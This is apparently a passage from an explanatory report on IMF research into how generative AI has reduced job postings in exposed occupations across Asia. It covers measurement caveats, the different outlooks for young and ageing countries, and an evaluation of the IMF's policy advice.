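*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that postings capture only what employers say they want when they recruit. AI may also change how many ads employers place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton in which generative AI leads employers to create more postings that they have less intention of filling. If hiring for exposed occupations fell by 19 percent and employers placed 11 percent more ads per hire, postings would fall by only 10 percent (0.81 × 1.11 ≈ 0.90). If employers in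 Asia did place more ads per hire, the IMF's figure understates the decline in hiring.

Age could explain much of the difference between the 10 percent in Asia and the 19 percent in the United States. For example, if 40 percent of exposed postings in Asia were for beginners, and those fell by 20 percent while the rest fell by a little over 3 percent, the total would fall by 10 percent. The IMF's economists could check this, since many ads state how much experience an applicant needs.

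The choice of exposure score also affects the results. In the payroll study, young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to support their own work. Liu and colleagues, who focused on the risk of substitution, found a larger decline than the IMF did. If the IMF's economists used the plain exposure score, which doesn't separate these two kinds of occupation, their result may be an average across both.

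Some of the disagreement is due to timing. In February 2026, the German government told parliament that there was no empirical evidence yet that AI was making it systematically harder to start a career, and mainly blamed the weak economy for the slump in IT jobs, according to heise online's *Federal Government*. By that autumn, both ifo and Ketheeswaran reported a negative effect on young workers. An effect that grows over several years is hard to find at first, though the later studies may also have used better methods.

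The American decline began before the Asian one, perhaps because US companies adopted AI earlier or because the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit exposed occupations harder in the US. If the second explanation is right, some of the American figures would overstate AI's effect and provide weaker support for the IMF's 10 percent figure.

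## What could follow for different countries, and what does the IMF advise?

The fall of nearly 10 percent is a single figure for 19 economies, but the IMF's economists expect AI to affect them very differently. India, Indonesia and the Philippines need jobs for their growing populations, and many of those jobs are in services that AI can increasingly perform. Ageing countries such as South Korea may need AI to make up for a shortage of workers. These expectations are based less on the job postings than on each country's mix of occupations and the age of its population.

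### Why poorer countries are less exposed today

The IMF estimates that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Hennig and Khan find a similar pattern within Asia, where they put the share at about half in advanced economies and about a quarter in emerging and developing ones.

Much of the difference comes from what people do for a living. Many workers in emerging Asia are still in agriculture, webindia123 notes. The World Bank (2025) says developing countries in East Asia and the Pacific have more routine manual work and less cognitive work than advanced economies. That leaves their workers more vulnerable to industrial robots than to AI, although AI-guided robots could eventually also take over manual jobs that are less routine.

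The invented figures below show how much two countries' overall exposure to AI can differ because of their mix of jobs alone. Each sector has the same share of exposed jobs in both countries.

| Sector | Exposed jobs in the sector | Workers in a poorer country | Workers in a richer country | New jobs in the poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 5% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Factories and construction | 10% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
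| Services | 60% | 35% | 75% | 80% |
| **Share of all these jobs exposed** | | **26%** | **47%** | **50%** |

The last column matters most for a growing country. In the poorer country, only a quarter of today's workers have jobs exposed to AI, but half of the jobs it is adding are exposed, because people are leaving farms for offices, shops and call centers.

### India, Indonesia and the Philippines

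The IMF argues that the jobs these three countries need to create are more exposed to AI than the jobs their people have now. Lee calls this the sharpest argument in the chapter. Countries that grew rich earlier moved much of their workforce from farms into factories. Factories now use more machinery and hire fewer people, so services have to supply more of the jobs. According to Neo (2026), in *IMF's Krishna Srinivasan on Asia Pacific economic outlook*, world trade has also become more fragmented, which makes it harder to create jobs through exports.

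Many graduates in the region already struggle to find suitable work. The IMF (2026) reported in its magazine *F&D* that youth unemployment in Asia is often highest among people with the most education. Lee cites figures from the chapter showing that graduate unemployment is close to 30 percent in some emerging economies and that about 70 percent of graduates in the Philippines do work that doesn't require a degree. These figures don't measure an effect of AI, but if AI also reduces hiring for office work, more graduates will compete for too few suitable jobs.

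The Philippines shows why exposure alone is a poor guide to how AI will affect workers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that about a third of the country's workers are highly exposed, but that AI is likely to complement the jobs of around 60 percent of them. That leaves roughly 13 percent of all workers in highly exposed jobs that AI is less likely to complement. The outsourcing industry, which runs call centers and does office work for foreign companies, has the highest share of jobs at risk.

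An International Labour Organization analysis found that between 21 and 28 percent of jobs in selected Southeast Asian countries are exposed to generative AI, but only 3 to 4 percent in the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand are at greater risk of being replaced entirely, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*. The gap between 13 and 4 percent is mostly due to different definitions, since a job can have low complementarity and still include many tasks that AI can't do.

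The World Bank considers moderately educated young workers in South Asia's business services and information technology sectors vulnerable. Jobs in these sectors are among those India would want to add.

### Where the 150 million jobs come from

Asia needs about 150 million new jobs over the next ten years, but sources differ on which countries that figure covers. bangkokbiznews gives it as the number developing Asia needs to absorb its young people, while Lee gives it for Asia and the Pacific as a whole. If the figure is a net total for the whole region, countries with growing working-age populations would need more than 150 million jobs, because the working-age populations of Japan and China are shrinking.

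Neither account explains the calculation. Economists usually derive such a number from population projections. For example, if the working-age population grew by 250 million and 60 percent of those people wanted jobs, the region would need 150 million more jobs. A number calculated this way does not depend on AI, so it does not measure how many jobs AI will destroy.

A modest fall in hiring can sharply reduce job creation. In the earlier example, an occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 20 percent leave each year. If it grows by 5 percent a year, employers hire 25,000 people in the first year, 20,000 to replace the leavers and 5,000 for new positions. If they hire 10 percent fewer people, or 22,500, the occupation adds only 2,500 jobs, half as many.

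The damage is smaller over a longer period, because a smaller workforce has fewer leavers to replace. If hiring stays 10 percent below what it would have been, the occupation adds about 48,000 jobs in ten years instead of 63,000, about a quarter fewer. If half of the 150 million jobs were expected to come from occupations like this one, about 18 million would not be created.

This illustrates why the IMF worries about young countries, but it would be a poor forecast for any of them because it treats the relative decline as a loss of hiring and assumes that the regional average applies everywhere. The measured effect looks small in Asia's low-income economies. Faster growth could also create jobs elsewhere. In March 2026, Georgieva said AI could add nearly 1 percentage point to Asia's annual economic growth if countries made good use of it, as Business Today (2026) reports.

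### Ageing countries may need the help

AI can help a country that is running out of workers. If employers need 100 accountants and retirements leave only 92, AI that makes each accountant about 9 percent more productive closes the gap without anyone losing a job. According to Lee, the IMF's economists expect ageing societies to benefit in this way if they manage the short-term shock well. AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026) reports that the IMF added in Bangkok that the benefit also depends on AI spreading evenly across the region instead of widening existing disparities.

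The second condition may be hard to meet. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses an overlapping-generations model to study who gains from AI and when. Well-prepared advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and see immediate growth gains. The resulting divergence is temporary in the model, but it could last a long time. Poorer countries might therefore fall behind because they use too little AI, even while they worry about losing service jobs to it.

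Workers also need the right skills for the jobs available. When AI reduces the need for accountants, a shortage of nurses or builders remains unless some people who would have become accountants train as nurses or builders instead.

Lee worries about young people in ageing countries. If companies cover staff shortages by giving AI to experienced workers and hiring fewer beginners, the country may benefit while its graduates can't start their careers. Employment figures for young South Koreans suggest this may already be happening. In Singapore, 74.4 percent of university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4 percent in 2024, according to Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*. A single year's drop could easily have other causes, but Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, sees less demand for entry-level workers and wants governments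 to treat it as a structural problem before it becomes a crisis.

South Korea could suffer if AI does too much office work, and also if global demand for AI falls. According to China Daily, Sonali Jain-Chandra of the IMF warned at the launch briefing that such a fall would hurt the country badly because it earns so much from making chips.

### Few workers change occupation

According to the chapter, only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, with no visible shift toward less exposed work. This finding must come from data on workers, because a job posting doesn't show what the person hired did before.

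If 5 percent of workers change occupation each year and everyone is equally likely to move, about 40 percent will have changed occupation at least once after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The real share is probably lower, since some people move repeatedly and others never do. Many moves are between similar occupations, such as from bookkeeper to payroll clerk, and leave the worker just as exposed to AI as before.

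Lee thinks staying put is the greatest risk, because the people affected by the fall in hiring have nowhere to go. I am less sure that the figures show this.

The decline has mainly made it harder for new people to enter the occupation, and a programmer who still has a job has no reason to become a nurse. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a hotel instead has not changed occupation, so the 5 percent would not include them. Comparing the first jobs of successive graduating classes would be a better test.

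The less exposed jobs that are available may also be unattractive. According to Daly (2026), in *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox*, Georgieva said in Bangkok that well-paid people with new skills spend more on services, which creates low-paid service jobs. She added that young people who would once have started in routine professional work end up serving coffee.

### A projection and three scenarios

The IMF's projection leaves out any effect on less exposed occupations, which is riskiest for countries where most people do less exposed work. If hiring falls by 10 percent in exposed occupations and doesn't change elsewhere, total hiring falls by 2.5 percent in a poorer country where a quarter of hiring is exposed, and by 5 percent in a richer country where half is. If hiring for less exposed work also fell by 2 percent, the losses would be 4 and 6 percent, which is 60 percent larger than projected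 for the poorer country and 20 percent larger for the richer one.

Lee describes three scenarios for AI's effects on work. In the slow one, many constraints hold AI back and the effects arrive gradually. In the fast one, the effects appear together in the next recession. The third is more disruptive.

The fast scenario could happen without a sudden improvement in AI. A company can learn during good years which work AI does well and still keep its staff, because business is growing and cutting jobs is unpleasant. When sales fall, it has to save money and already knows which work to hand to AI, so employment can drop quickly. In the occupation with 100,000 workers, a 10 percent cut in hiring takes more than ten years to reduce employment by 9 percent, while a complete hiring freeze takes about half a year.

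Lee finds this scenario the most realistic. The postings data can't confirm it, because the gap stopped growing while a technology boom was lifting much of the region. But the data are consistent with it, since the fast scenario would produce a flat gap in good times before the recession.

For the disruptive scenario, the IMF's economists ask, but don't settle, whether competition policy should stop a few companies from dominating AI and whether workers should have rights over their know-how. Such rights would matter if an employer recorded how an experienced claims handler works and used the records to build a system that replaces the handler. The economists also ask about taxing the profits from AI and about "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls itself.

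### A tsunami with no apparent impact

On 12 October, Georgieva called AI's effect on jobs "a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Three days later she wrote that AI had so far had no apparent impact on the job market. Fore also quotes her as wanting to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people", though she added that this might change.

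The statements are compatible because the first is a forecast and the others describe the present. Georgieva wrote, in the same sentence as "no apparent impact", that the nature of work was changing and that this was likely to accelerate. Daly reports that Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, similarly said that the data show AI replacing jobs in certain professions in most countries, but that no effect is visible in the total.

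However, the evidence is stronger for the claim about the present than for the forecast. Employment statistics can support the claim about the present, and the postings are consistent with it. But the postings offer little support for a tsunami, because the decline had stopped deepening by April 2026. Georgieva has to base her forecast on the expectation that AI will keep improving and that companies will use it for much more than they do now.

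She was already using the tsunami image in Beijing in December 2025, when she called for adaptable skills and stronger safety nets (Caixin Global, 2025). The warning is also hard to prove wrong because it has no date. If employment is still growing in 2028, one could still say that the tsunami is coming more slowly than expected. The IMF could make the warning testable by naming a measure and a period, such as the share of graduates who find professional work within a year.

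### What the IMF advises

Srinivasan wants governments in Southeast Asia to retrain workers and build education systems that support lifelong learning, China Daily reports. He also distinguishes AI adoption from AI diffusion, by which he means spreading the benefits across industries and the population. Georgieva's recommendations for all countries include unemployment insurance, retraining programs, flexible labor markets and tax systems that neither favor nor hinder automation too much.

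The job postings support some of this much better than the rest.

| Advice | Support from the postings |
|---|---|
| Teach people to use AI | Good evidence that employers want these skills, little that a course leads to a job |
| Help more companies to use AI | Some, since firms that ask for AI skills increased hiring faster, but they may have been growing anyway |
| Make it easier to change occupation | None directly, because postings don't follow workers |
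| Provide unemployment insurance | Little, because postings don't count layoffs |
| Keep taxes neutral between workers and machines | None |
| Review competition policy and taxes on AI profits | None |

Advice can be sensible without evidence from the job postings. The case for tax neutrality, for example, rests on ordinary economics. If a worker costs a company 100 in wages and 20 in payroll taxes, the company will prefer software that costs 110, even though the worker would do the job for 100. Without the payroll tax, or with an equal tax on the software, the company would keep the worker. A high tax on automation would cause the opposite mistake by keeping people in work that a machine could do more cheaply.

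Taxes also matter because governments collect much of their revenue from wages. A shift of income from workers to the owners of AI systems could leave governments with less money just as more people need help. Georgieva wants governments to re-examine their budget plans with this in mind, and admits that high debt will force hard choices.

Unemployment insurance fits the observed problem less well because it usually pays people who have lost a job after contributing for some time. The fall in postings mostly affects people looking for their first job, who have often contributed nothing, and informal workers generally have no such insurance. Subsidies for hiring beginners would reach first-time job seekers more directly.

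Governments in poorer countries may have to start with basics such as internet access. Georgieva writes that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries, and at the Bangkok panel she said that half of Africa's people have no internet access. Singapore can go further. Ayesha Khanna, who runs the company Addo AI, told the same panel that the country subsidizes training and gives businesses hundreds of millions of dollars to transform themselves so they can employ the newly trained workers.

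### Objections to the advice

Much of the advice predates the evidence from job postings. Hennig and Khan recommended retraining, safety nets and education in January 2025, nearly two years before the IMF published those results. The advice may still be right, but the finding that hiring fell and then levelled off seems to have changed it very little. A government would want to know whether the levelling off makes retraining less urgent, or whether it should use the pause to prepare for the fast scenario.

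Retraining also helps only if there are jobs to train for. When 100 qualified people apply for 90 positions, a course can change who gets hired, but ten people will still not get a job. Macklem said it is easy to see which jobs are disappearing but hard to identify the new ones, so governments may pay for the wrong courses.

Lee disagrees mainly about priorities, and thinks South Korea should worry less about how fast companies adopt AI and more about how fast people can move to other work. He would support companies that hire beginners and teach them to work with AI, and he would replace some of the income people lose while they move to less exposed jobs. Otherwise, he argues, the country will fill today's labor shortage in a way that leaves the next generation less skilled, because people who never get a first job can't become the experienced workers companies will want later.

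Companies have little reason to solve this by themselves. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the Bangkok panel that his company has hired experienced people because it needs them to manage its "virtual workers". A company that trains a beginner pays for the training, but a competitor can hire that person three years later. Each company may save money by leaving the training to others, even if all of them end up short of experienced staff. This is a stronger argument for subsidizing first jobs than any evidence from the postings, and it holds even if AI caused only part of the 10 percent fall.
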